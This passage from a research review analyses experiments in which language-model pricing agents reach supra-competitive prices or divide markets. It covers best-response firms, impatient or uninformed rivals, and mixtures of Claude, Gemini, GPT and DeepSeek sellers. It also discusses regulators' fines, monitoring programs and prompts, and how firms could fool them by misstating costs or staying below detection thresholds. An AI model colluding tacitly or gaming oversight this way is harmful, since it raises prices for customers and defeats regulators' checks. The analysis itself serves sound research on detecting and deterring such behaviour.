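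The models running the other firms also moved closer to their Nash outputs, which Deshpande and Jacobson call a "trickle-down" effect. But the market's formulas suggest that the best-response agents alone could have produced most of the price drop. Suppose all five firms start 18% below their Nash outputs, which puts the price 22% above the Nash level. If some of them switch to best-responding and the others keep their outputs fixed, the price settles as follows.

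| Firms that best-respond | Their output before and after | Price above Nash |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Largest | 287 → 373 | 10% |
| Smallest | 41 → 127 | 10% |
| Two largest | 287 → 361, 205 → 269 | 4% |
| Two smallest | 123 → 188, 41 → 99 | 6% |

Two best-responders close about four-fifths of the gap, as they did in the textbook market with five producers. The other firms' adjustment therefore accounts for at most a few percentage points. Those firms also had little reason to adjust, because once the two largest firms best-respond, the third-largest would gain only about 3% in sales profit by doing the same.

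The table also shows that when all firms have cut output by the same percentage, a single best-responder lowers the price by the same amount whatever its size, so small firms can discipline the market too. But the largest firm needs to expand by only 30%, to slightly more than its Nash output, while the smallest has to triple its output. If the smallest firm stopped at 75 units, one and a half times its Nash output, the price would still be 17% above the Nash level. A firm can therefore compete harder than its rivals and still have little effect on the price because it does not grow enough.

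In practice, few small producers could triple their output at a constant unit cost, so a firm's size probably matters because it limits capacity. Deshpande and Jacobson did not test this directly, because they never replaced a small firm with a best-response agent. A run in which only the smallest firm best-responds would be useful and easy to add.

### How strong the evidence is

Three runs per setting is very few, given that the all-model price varied from 12% to 32% above the Nash level. If best-response agents had no effect, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that the three runs with two such agents had the three lowest prices out of six. The six-firm experiment also showed a drop in price, although it has only two runs for each setting with best-responders. Together with the arithmetic above, this makes it likely that the drop is real, but its exact size is much less certain.

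The best-response agents were also present from the start, when every firm's prompt described the Nash outcome. When GPT-4 played against itself, the price climbed gradually before levelling off. The experiment therefore shows that best-responders can stop prices from rising, but not that they can lower a high price the models have already settled on. The formulas suggest they could, since the table's calculation starts from restricted output. But models that had found a profitable arrangement might respond by cutting output further or starting a price war.

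Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the models held back deliberately. Their best evidence is that GPT-4 found the Nash output against the two theory-based agents but not against itself. They add that the smallest firm produced more than its Nash output, so the model is not simply biased toward low numbers. These are reasonable points, but another copy of GPT-4 is harder to learn about than a Nash agent, because both copies are experimenting at once. A model could therefore learn well against a Nash agent and badly against a copy of itself.

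They also checked whether the models could optimise. The maximum investment was the most profitable choice in every period with two firms and in 99.8% of decisions with five, and the models usually invested close to it. However, investing the maximum pays whenever a firm produces at least 40% of its Nash output, and the prompt states the maximum twice. Choosing it is therefore weak evidence that a model can find the right output, which is less obvious.

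Deshpande and Jacobson also took every pair of outputs that the two models had chosen and calculated what would happen if both firms switched to best-responding. On average, the firms came within 1% of the Nash outputs after three steps. Any agent with the market's true formulas could best-respond this way, but the models did not have them, so the calculation cannot show that the models saw a more profitable output and declined it.

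The models would also lose little profit by failing to optimise. If both firms make 100 units, each earns 85, and a firm that switched to its best response would earn only 5 more. A model could easily miss a gain that small while its rival's output was changing too.

Deshpande and Jacobson suggest that either a threat or a kind of trust keeps output low. A direct test would force one model to expand for a few periods and see whether the other retaliates, but they did not run it. They could also have used the models' written notes. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a link between what a model writes and what it charges does not show that the writing affects the price. Replacing the notes, as Fish and colleagues did with their sellers' written plans, would test whether they affect output.

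### Newer models in quantity markets

Deshpande and Jacobson ran their experiments between August 2024 and March 2025, and all the results with five and six firms come from GPT-4, even though OpenAI had released newer models. They chose GPT-4 because, to their surprise, it did better than GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in early tests. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models and a best-response firm.

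The closest experiments use two firms that can each make two products, so the firms can collude by each leaving one product to the other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. Many of the pairs divided the market. In one GPT-4.1 run, each firm became the only seller of the product it could make more cheaply, and customers' total gain from buying was about 73% of its Nash equilibrium level.

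Once a firm had left a market, it never went back. Lin and colleagues interpret this as fear of retaliation, which fits the incentives in that run. If each firm makes the monopoly quantity of its own product, it earns 1,800 per round. It could earn another 200 by selling some of the other product, but if its rival did the same and both settled at the Nash level, each would earn only 1,444. Because no firm re-entered a market, the experiment does not show how the models would have responded to re-entry.

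*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation and the dominance of one firm in each product exceeded their levels at the Nash equilibrium. Half of the 90 runs without rules scored 4. Pairs of different models averaged 2.9 to 3.6 and pairs of the same model 2.8 to 3.2, so mixing models did not reliably prevent market division.

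These results make it unlikely that only GPT-4 shows restraint. They cannot confirm the effect of a best-response firm, because neither study included one. The scores in *Institutional AI* also measure who sells what, and firms can divide a market without raising prices as much as a cartel would.

### Regulating only the largest firms

Deshpande and Jacobson propose that regulators could require only the largest few firms to best-respond. The table above gives some support for choosing the largest, since they would need to expand least. But Deshpande and Jacobson's best-response agents used the true demand curve, which a real firm would have to estimate.

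In the two-firm market, a 1% increase in total output lowers the price by about 1%. Suppose one firm believes the price falls by 1.5% instead, while its rival keeps making 150 units. The firm will settle on 97 units, and the price will be 22% above the Nash level, even though the firm is sincerely following the rule. If it believes the price falls by only 0.5%, it will make 260 units and push the price 27% below the Nash level. A regulator that saw only the outputs could mistake the firm's behavior for collusion in the first case and predatory pricing in the second.

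Firms could also abuse this uncertainty. If both firms claimed a unit cost of 0.75 instead of 0.50, their apparent best responses would lead to a price of 1.50. Each would earn 85, the same as if they had agreed to make 100 units each. Each could also present its calculations as proof that it was competing. The regulator would need to verify their costs to catch them.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that a regulator check sellers that set prices by applying a statistical test to the data their pricing programs collect, instead of prescribing each decision. The test would check whether a program had missed systematic opportunities to earn more. It resembles the internal-regret standard that Nisan and Zerah connect to competitive prices. The regulator would not need to know demand in advance, but the seller would have to gather enough data on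 prices it does not usually charge.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) relaxes the original requirement that a program keep trying every possible price. It also concedes that a program can pass by pretending to have higher costs than it does. Giving the regulator a good record of prices and sales therefore doesn't solve this problem.

A firm could follow some rules without knowing demand, such as copying whichever output earned the most last period. *Evolving Rules* (2025) cites an earlier result that if all firms in a Cournot market follow this rule, they end up at the price-taking outcome, which is more competitive than the Nash equilibrium. But the rule makes little sense for firms of very different sizes, because a firm with 5% of the market cannot sensibly copy the output of one with 35%.

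Regulators could also test models before firms use them, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues for requiring such tests. A test that used only theory-based agents as opponents could mislead, since GPT-4 chose the Nash output against both of those agents and raised prices only against itself. A useful test would have to pair the model with copies of itself, and probably with the other models it is likely to compete against.

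Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried fines instead. A program checked for signs of market division and could warn a firm, then take 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, then suspend it. The share of runs with the highest collusion score fell from 50% to 6%. A written ban in the prompt, with no penalties, reduced that share only to 44%, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose under the ban.

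This approach does not require anyone to calculate a best response, and it applies to firms of every size. But the program fined firms for much the same patterns that determined the collusion score, so the score was almost bound to fall if the models reacted to fines at all. Firms that learned the thresholds might stay just below them, or make some of each product while keeping total output low. To show that fines restore competition, an experiment would also need to report how close prices came to the Nash level.

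## Language-model sellers facing an impatient or less informed rival

A seller that puts little weight on future profits or cannot see its rivals' prices can also undermine collusion. A firm that uses a language model can set both conditions in the prompt. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two patient sellers that saw each other's prices charged 22% more than the Nash price. The gap was 10% when one seller was impatient and 7% when one could not see its rival's prices.

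Fish and colleagues had already shown that two identical language-model sellers reach supra-competitive prices by themselves. They put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price 1.925, and told them in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. Both versions of the prompt led to prices above the Nash level, but prices were higher with the version that stressed profit than with the one that included a reminder that lower prices sell more. The sellers also wrote plans for later periods, which mentioned price wars in 239 sentences, nearly always as something to avoid. In the test mentioned earlier, planting such a sentence in a seller's plans raised its price by about 0.04 on average. Newer models do much the same. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 sellers with the profit-focused prompt charged an average of 1.79.

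### Why the less patient seller sets the limit

Keppo and colleagues' model has two sellers and starts from the trigger-strategy threshold given earlier, (D − C)/(D − N), where D, C and N are the profits from undercutting, colluding and playing the Nash price. For simplicity, each seller can charge only the collusive price or the Nash price. Both sellers must meet the threshold to sustain collusion, so it depends on whether the less patient one does.

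In the earlier market with two different products, where the Nash price is 4 and the joint-monopoly price 5.50, the threshold for a collusive price p works out at (p − 4)/3. Colluding at 5.50 takes a discount factor of 0.5, while colluding at 4.60 takes only 0.2. If one seller has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.2, they can collude at 4.60 but no higher. If the second seller's discount factor is zero, they cannot collude at all. (The limits in the earlier discussion of Baker's theory were slightly lower because sellers there could choose their most profitable undercut.)

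The second version of the model adds a probability ρ that a seller notices when its rival undercuts. If it doesn't notice, there is no punishment and collusion simply continues. The threshold for the rival becomes

(D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

At a collusive price of 5.50, a rival needs a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + ρ) to keep from undercutting, where ρ is the probability that it would be caught. A rival that is sure to be caught needs a discount factor of 0.5, but one with a 25% chance of being caught needs 0.8. If ρ is zero, even a very patient rival will undercut, because a seller that cannot see prices cannot credibly threaten to punish. The better-informed seller therefore has more reason to cheat.

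### Patience and information in a prompt

Keppo and colleagues ran their experiments in the same logit market as Fish and colleagues. Their main model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, small enough for a firm to run on its own computers. In each period, the prompt instructed the model to maximise discounted profit and included its unit cost, discount factor, previous strategy and up to 100 periods of market history, but not the demand formula. Patient sellers had a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones had zero. A well-informed seller saw its own prices, sales and profits as well as its rival's past prices, while a poorly informed one saw only its own results.

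Each setting had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row. Keppo and colleagues sometimes call this point the start of sustained collusion, but it only means that the sellers were charging similar prices, and two impatient sellers charging the Nash price reached it too.

| Sellers | Average price | Rise over Nash | Share of the way from Nash to monopoly |
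|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| Patient and impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 32% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| Patient, with unequal data | 1.58 | 7% | 23% |
| Patient and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | 7% |
| Patient and adaptive Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% | 24% |
| Large and small model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | 67% |

The two pairs with a Q-learner never settled. For these pairs, the table shows the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last period, which understates the average. In the other settings, the average price varied by only 0.01 to 0.03 between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences.

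### One impatient seller

The impatient seller cut the price rise by more than half but did not eliminate it, although the model predicts no collusion with a discount factor of zero. In a typical run, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60.

Price leadership can explain most of the remaining rise. If the impatient seller always chooses its best response, it follows its rival part of the way up, and the patient seller's most profitable steady price is about 1.64. The best response to that is about 1.55. The average price is then 8% above the Nash level, close to the 10% in the experiment. The patient seller may have reached 1.65 by luck, since any price between 1.60 and 1.70 would have earned it nearly as much. But the calculation shows that prices can stay this high without any threat of punishment. One impatient seller may therefore have ended tacit collusion in the narrow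 sense, where the threat of punishment keeps prices high, while still leaving prices above the competitive level.

Roughly half of the drop in the average price to 1.62 came from the patient seller cutting its own price. If it had stayed at 1.80 and the impatient seller had charged its best response of 1.61, the average would have been about 1.71. The impatient seller was present from the first period, so the experiment shows that such a seller can keep the price from rising as far, but not that it can bring down a high price once two patient sellers have settled on one.

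Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience disrupt collusion. Their results fit the simpler explanation that impatience lowers prices. Prices rose 22% with no impatient seller, 10% with one and not at all with two, so the mixed pair was about halfway between the two identical pairs. A regulator who wanted low prices would prefer two impatient sellers to a mixed pair.

Fish and colleagues found no such effect when they told both sellers that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction, and the sellers' plans mentioned price wars more often. The two results may be compatible, because any seller with a discount factor below 1 prefers earlier profit, including the patient sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. Keppo and colleagues report prices only for discount factors of 0.95 and zero, and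 few firms would tell their pricing software to ignore the future, as a factor of zero does. A discount factor of 0.5 would be a more realistic test.

When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profit-focused prompt and the other the prompt that mentioned undercutting, both still charged more than the Nash price. The profit-focused seller charged less than it did against a copy of itself and earned less than its rival. This resembles the patient and impatient pair, in that one seller undercut and the other lowered its price only partway.

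### One seller that cannot see prices

When only one seller could see its rival's past prices, the informed seller typically charged 1.55 and the uninformed one 1.60. The model correctly predicts which seller would undercut, but it assumes that both start at a high price and that the uninformed one fails to notice when its rival cuts. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the sellers never reached such a high price. The uninformed seller chose 1.60 in the second period and stayed there. Its rival tried 1.65 early on, got no response, and later undercut it.

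The uninformed seller could also have detected a large price cut by its rival from its own sales. If both sellers charge 1.80, each sells to 41% of customers. If one cuts its price to 1.61, the other's share falls to 28%. Demand in this market has no random element, so if a seller had not changed its own price, only a price cut by its rival could explain such a drop. Detecting a cut this way would be much harder in a real market, where sales also vary for other reasons.

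Keppo and colleagues did not test two uninformed sellers, so they cannot separate the effect of unequal information from the effect of less information. In the model, hiding prices from both sellers would raise the threshold for both, which suggests that less information is what matters. Deng and colleagues' results with Q-learners also suggest this, since prices came close to the Nash level when neither learner saw its rival's last price.

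### A rival that uses another algorithm

To test a mixture of algorithms, Keppo and colleagues first trained two Q-learners together until their choices had not changed for 100,000 periods. They then paired one of the Q-learners with a patient DeepSeek seller. The Q-learner either stopped learning ("frozen") or continued to learn ("adaptive"). Prices kept fluctuating. At times the DeepSeek seller held its price steady and generated text about wanting to encourage cooperation, but it cut its price when the Q-learner charged less.

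Keppo and colleagues argue that Q-learners cannot interpret a language model's signals. But each Q-learner had also just been separated from the partner it had adapted to, and this alone may explain the result. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained Q-learners with new partners of exactly the same kind, the price fell to about 4% above the Nash level, between the 2% and 8% that Keppo and colleagues found. Pairing Q-learners from different training runs would have been a useful control.

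A less capable rival does not necessarily compete harder. When the model with 32 billion parameters faced one with 14 billion, prices ended up nearly as high as with two large models, though they took more than twice as long to settle. In a typical run, the large model kept its price fairly steady while the small one tried different prices and then gradually followed. The large model settled at 1.75, slightly below the small one's 1.80, and so earned more.

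### Three, four and five patient sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers. They report prices 36% above the two-seller Nash price of 1.47 with three sellers, 11% above with four and 3% above with five. The Nash price falls as sellers are added, so these figures understate how far prices were above the Nash price for each number of sellers.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Nash price for that number | Rise over that Nash price | Share of the way to monopoly |
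|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 26% |

Measured against the right benchmark, four sellers raised the price by as large a percentage as two did, though they did not get as close to the joint-monopoly price. Five sellers still charged at least 15% more than the Nash price. Their average price was probably higher, because these runs did not settle and the table again uses the lowest price in the last period. Five prices are also less likely than two to stay within 5% of each other, so failing that test is weak evidence of competition.

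The three DeepSeek sellers reached the joint-monopoly price almost exactly. This result is the most surprising, because groups of three people in the laboratory usually produced around the Nash quantity. The joint-monopoly price was 2.00, which may have helped the sellers, since they could all settle on a round number without knowing the demand formula.

### The check with GPT-5-mini

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per setting. Compared with the Nash price, two patient sellers charged 57% more, a pair with unequal data charged 42% more, a patient seller paired with an impatient one charged 36% more, and two impatient sellers charged 29% less. The settings rank in mostly the same order as with DeepSeek, but the prices are much more extreme.

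The two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, well above the joint-monopoly price. At that price, 64% of customers buy nothing and each seller earns 0.239, barely more than the Nash profit of 0.223. The patient and impatient pair averaged 2.00, at which each would earn about 0.333, close to the joint-monopoly maximum of 0.337. The impatient seller therefore lowered the price but brought the pair's profits much closer to that maximum. The collusion index, which is based on profits, would rise from 0.14 to about 0.96.

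The impatient pairs were not maximising their current profit either. They charged about 1.05, and each seller earned a tenth of the Nash profit. One seller in a pair could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price to 1.33 while the other kept its price unchanged. GPT-5-mini may have followed the textbook case of identical goods, where competition drives the price down to cost. Whatever the reason, giving a language model a discount factor of zero does not guarantee that it will behave as theory predicts for an impatient seller.

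### Keeping algorithms diverse

Keppo and colleagues suggest that policymakers encourage competing firms to use different kinds of pricing algorithms. The evidence from German petrol stations seems to support this, since margins rose only where every station in the market adopted pricing software. However, models of different sizes colluded almost as well as identical ones, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that models from different companies divided markets about as much as identical models did. A rule that required only variety could therefore leave prices high, and it would help more if it brought in a seller that competed.

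Firms might also remove the useful differences themselves. Suppose two owners can each tell their language model to be patient or impatient. The prices the DeepSeek sellers charged imply these profits per period.

| Own instruction | Profit if the rival is patient | Profit if the rival is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.327 | 0.264 |
| Impatient | 0.298 | 0.223 |

An owner earns more by making its seller patient, whatever the rival chooses, so both owners would choose patience. An impatient seller earns more than its patient rival (0.298 against 0.264), but it would earn still more if it became patient too. The figures for the mixed pair come from a single typical run, but the differences are too large for small price changes to reverse.

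Keppo and colleagues recommend that merger authorities check whether a merger would make firms' pricing objectives more alike. In this market, it would make more sense to ask whether the merger would replace an impatient objective with a patient one. Baker's theory of mavericks leads to the same question.

Limits on data sharing would also work against the firms' interests. With unequal data, the informed seller earned about 0.277 and the uninformed one 0.248, while two informed sellers earned 0.327 each. Both would earn more if the informed seller shared its data, so firms have good reason to share if the law lets them. Keppo and colleagues cite the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which makes software for setting rents. The settlement targets the use of competitors' non-public data. Their experiment gives this approach some support, but it hid every past price from one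 seller, which authorities can hardly do where prices are public.

### Telling models not to collude

A simpler approach is to tell the models not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, the price that two patient sellers charged fell from 2.31 to 1.04. That is almost what two impatient sellers charged without the instruction, and far below the Nash price. No firm would willingly use a prompt that cost it nearly all its profit, and Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that an authority would struggle to check which prompt a firm used.

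Other experiments found prompts less effective. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers given Fish and colleagues' profit-focused prompt charged an average of 1.73. Warning them that the market was monitored lowered this to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried the written ban in their quantity market. Average collusion scores fell from 3.2 to 2.4 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 for GPT-5 Mini, which had followed instructions closely in the pricing experiment.

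The type of market may explain the disagreement. A seller with a single price can easily guess that avoiding collusion means charging less. A producer with two products may not realise that making mostly the cheaper one counts as dividing the market, because it would partly specialise at the Nash equilibrium anyway. The wording of the instructions also differed, and no experiment has tried the same instruction in both markets. For now, a prompt's success in one market is weak evidence that it will work in another.

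Penalties worked more consistently. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a fine deters collusion if

p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding

where p is the chance that the program detects the collusion and S is the penalty. In Lin and colleagues' example, where dividing the market raised each firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800 per round, the expected penalty would have to be at least 356. A 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, which is enough if detection is certain but not if the chance is only 50%. Detection was frequent in the experiment, and the program imposed 427 fines over 90 runs.

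*Mitigating Emergent Collusion* tested an undisclosed penalty, which the sellers saw only as lower profits. Whenever a seller charged more than the Nash price, a program added the overcharge to that seller's record. Each period, the program multiplied the accumulated overcharge by a probability of detection, which rose with the average market price, and deducted the result from the seller's profit. The average price fell to 1.51, about 2% above the Nash level, and in the last 50 periods the penalty took less than 5% of the sellers' profits. To calculate such a penalty, a real authority would need to know the Nash price, and therefore both costs and demand.

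The same study also added a third seller that set its price at random, averaging about 1.47, regardless of what the others did. The two language models then charged 1.33, below the Nash price of 1.38 for a market with such a seller. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adding a third patient seller raised the price to the joint-monopoly level.

The comparison tentatively suggests that the kind of seller matters more than the number, although the two experiments used different models and prompts. It isn't clear which feature of the random seller had this effect. Its prices were low on average, but they also varied unpredictably, which may have made it harder for the other two to coordinate. A test with a third seller that charged 1.47 every period would show whether low prices alone are enough.

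## Four companies' language models in one market

Most experiments with language-model sellers put a model against copies of itself, but competing shops may well buy pricing tools built on different companies' models. In September 2026, Lee mixed models from four companies in the four-seller market used throughout this report, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.05. In some mixtures, prices ended up closer to the joint-monopoly price than to the Nash price, because models that tended to keep prices high led the others to raise theirs.

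Lee chose each company's cheapest model: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. All four ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Lee prompted each seller to maximise long-run profit. The prompt included the seller's cost and the number of sellers, but not the demand formula or any mention of undercutting or coordination. Each period, a seller saw everyone's prices and its own sales and profits for the last 20 periods, along with two short notes it had written.

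There were 11 combinations of models: all four sellers used the same model, two used one model and two used another, or each used a different one. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results below come from the last 50 periods of each run.

### Each model against its copies

| Four sellers using | Collusion index | Average price | Markets near Nash | Markets far above monopoly price | Markets that settled |
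|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from joint monopoly, and Gemini sellers captured 72%. Every Claude seller opened at 2.50 and every Gemini seller at 3.00, so both kinds of market began with price cuts. The Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 periods on a shared price between 1.75 and 2.25. Most Gemini markets also settled near the joint-monopoly price, but four stayed far above it, some at the opening price of 3.00.

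Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the Nash level after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled between 1.60 and 2.20. In their notes, the DeepSeek sellers described both outcomes as tacit collusion, while Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 described a stable cooperative equilibrium. The notes are therefore an unreliable measure of how competitive a market is.

GPT sellers captured none of the extra profit, but not because they competed. In 14 of their 20 markets, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, which left customers worse off than under a cartel. In two other markets, prices fell below cost. The sellers' notes contained no profit calculations, only rules such as staying close to rivals' prices and adjusting when the gap grew too large. If all four sellers follow such a rule, their prices don't depend on profit and can drift up or down.

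### Mixing the models

The next table compares each mixture with the average of the single-model markets for the models it contains.

| Mixture | Index | Single-model average | Price | Single-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
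| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

Mixing the companies' models did not reliably reduce Lee's index of collusion, which averaged 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model ones. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

Prices averaged 1.72 in the mixed markets and 2.08 in the single-model ones, and no mixture had a higher price than its single-model average. The price and index results differ because overpricing also lowers the index. Most of the difference in price comes from GPT, which drifted less far above the monopoly price when other models were in the market. Prices in the mixtures without GPT averaged 1.82, compared with 1.90 in the corresponding single-model markets.

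The Gemini and Claude mixture had the highest index of all 11 combinations, even though its price was almost exactly the average for its two models. Nineteen of its 20 markets ended close to the joint-monopoly price, so customers were about as badly off as under a cartel. The mixture earned more as a result, since some Gemini markets had ended above that price and some Claude markets below it.

The mixture of Gemini and DeepSeek shows the clearest upward effect on prices. When two Gemini sellers replaced two of the four DeepSeek sellers, the average price rose from 1.51 to 1.82, and the remaining DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. Only one of these 20 mixed markets ended near the Nash level, compared with ten of the all-DeepSeek markets. DeepSeek also lowered prices in Gemini markets. Replacing two of the four Gemini sellers with DeepSeek sellers reduced the average from 2.29 to 1.82, about half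 of the way to Nash. Each model affected the other's prices, and the mixed-market average was slightly below the midpoint of the two single-model averages.

DeepSeek had a stronger effect on Claude. Two DeepSeek sellers in a Claude market lowered the average price from 1.91 to 1.56, closing 60% of the gap to the Nash price. Two best-responders would close 42% of the gap if the other two sellers stayed at the joint-monopoly price. The DeepSeek sellers closed more of it because the Claude sellers also lowered their prices, to 1.59. A competitive minority in a price market depends on this kind of copying, but two sellers out of four are not a minority, and no market had one DeepSeek seller and three sellers using the same other model.

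Lee attributes these differences to the sellers' early pricing. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices after about half of all new undercuts. After that, they did so only about a fifth of the time, so the price reached by then tended to last. Gemini started and stopped at higher prices than Claude. Claude's prices moved further down alongside DeepSeek, which cut its own price after 63% of early undercuts.

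The opening price cannot fully explain the results. DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average, higher than Claude, yet prices in its own markets ended much lower. GPT had the lowest average opening price, 1.87, but its own markets ended with the highest prices. Making Gemini sellers open at 2.00, or DeepSeek sellers at 3.00, would show how much the opening price matters.

The market with all four models had an average price of 1.41, the closest to the Nash price, but individual runs varied widely. Three ended near joint monopoly, seven at an intermediate level and ten in the category Lee calls near Nash, which also includes runs with profits well below the Nash level. For the overall index to be as low as 0.02, sellers in those ten runs must have earned, on average, at least about a third less than the Nash profit. Some of these runs probably ended in a price war, with prices below the Nash level.

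Most differences between individual mixtures are uncertain. After Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures, only the drop in the four-model market remained significant, and only on one of two tests (p = 0.049). The effect for Gemini and GPT changed sign between runs on consecutive days.

The quantity market studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is a weak parallel. Both mixed pairs that included Gemini divided the products more than their single-model average, while the pair without Gemini divided them slightly less. But each pair had only 15 runs, and two of the three differences were small.

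### Prices that never settle

Mixing models did not by itself make prices unstable. Lee counted a market as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods. Without GPT, 50 of the 60 mixed markets settled, compared with 52 of 60 single-model markets. With two GPT sellers, only six of 60 did. Judging from the price paths, GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly toward their rivals' prices, and the rivals kept responding.

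Of the 60 markets with two GPT sellers, only 20 ended near the Nash level, although sellers who never agree on a high price might be expected to struggle to maintain one. Sixteen ended near joint monopoly, nine in between, ten far above the monopoly price and five below cost. The other model seems to have influenced prices. The average price was 2.06 with Gemini, almost exactly the joint-monopoly price, and 1.55 with Claude or DeepSeek.

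A disruptive seller is therefore not necessarily competitive. GPT sellers kept prices moving, but they didn't consistently look for their most profitable price, which is what drives a best-responder toward the Nash level.

### Why the undercutters do not break the price

In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. DeepSeek earned more in 14 of the 20 runs, Gemini earned more in one, and the other five were tied.

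At these average prices, the demand formula gives each Gemini seller a profit of 0.167 and each DeepSeek seller 0.197. If both Gemini sellers matched the lower price, they would earn 0.178 each, so not matching it costs them about 6%. They still earn about twice the Nash profit of 0.08, and a price war could cost them much more than 6%.

The DeepSeek sellers undercut much less than a best-responder would. If the other three kept their prices, a DeepSeek seller could earn about 0.257 by charging 1.51, nearly a third more than it earned at 1.79. But such a large cut would take many more customers from Gemini and might provoke a response. Undercutting by a few cents makes a seller better off than its rivals without bringing down the price they all benefit from.

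Lee connects this pattern to the theory of price leadership. In 1951, Jesse Markham distinguished leadership by a dominant firm from "barometric" leadership, in which other firms use one firm's price as a signal to coordinate their own. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner showed in 1990 that leadership can help firms with different information sustain collusion in a repeated game. Leading is costly because the followers can charge slightly less and sell more, much as firms outside a cartel profit when its members keep prices high.

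The order of profits fits this theory. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The differences between Claude and Gemini were small, and 14 of their 20 markets ended in a tie. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. GPT earned less for a different reason. Its average price was close to its rivals' prices, but it timed its adjustments badly, so it tended to be too expensive just after a rival cut its price and too cheap just after a rival raised it.

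Gemini may have been less strategic than the word "leader" suggests. All the models except GPT usually opened well above the joint-monopoly price, so Gemini led mainly by ending its price cuts sooner rather than by raising its price. It also opened at 3.00 whichever models it faced, and the prompt did not identify the models its rivals were using.

Still, this form of leadership can be profitable. Sellers in an all-DeepSeek market had an average index of 0.24. Two owners who switched to Gemini would have raised their index to 0.59, although the two who stayed with DeepSeek would have gained more. In an all-Gemini market, two owners who switched to DeepSeek would have raised their index from 0.72 to 0.87. A mixture of leaders and undercutters could therefore last, because neither side would have a reason to change models, and its price would be much closer to the joint monopoly price than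 to the Nash price. However, this calculation assumes that two owners switch together, and one owner switching alone might fare differently.

### Pulling simple rules upward

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a market where undercutting should be far more damaging. The goods were identical, so the cheapest seller served every customer. Each unit cost 0.10 to make, customers would pay up to 0.36, and sellers set prices in steps of 0.013. With two sellers, the highest Nash price was 0.126.

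Google's Gemini 3 Flash first faced a rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a period without sales. From the third period on, the model charged the same price as the rule. They split the customers, which counted as a sale, so the rule raised its price and the model followed. By period 21, both charged the maximum of 0.36, and they stayed there until the run ended at 100 periods.

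The model did even better against a rule that always charged one step less than its rival's last price. Every five periods, the model returned its price to 0.36, then cut it before the rule did.

| Period | Rule's price | Model's price | Who sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.360 | Rule |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.334 | Model |
| 3 | 0.321 | 0.308 | Model |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.282 | Model |
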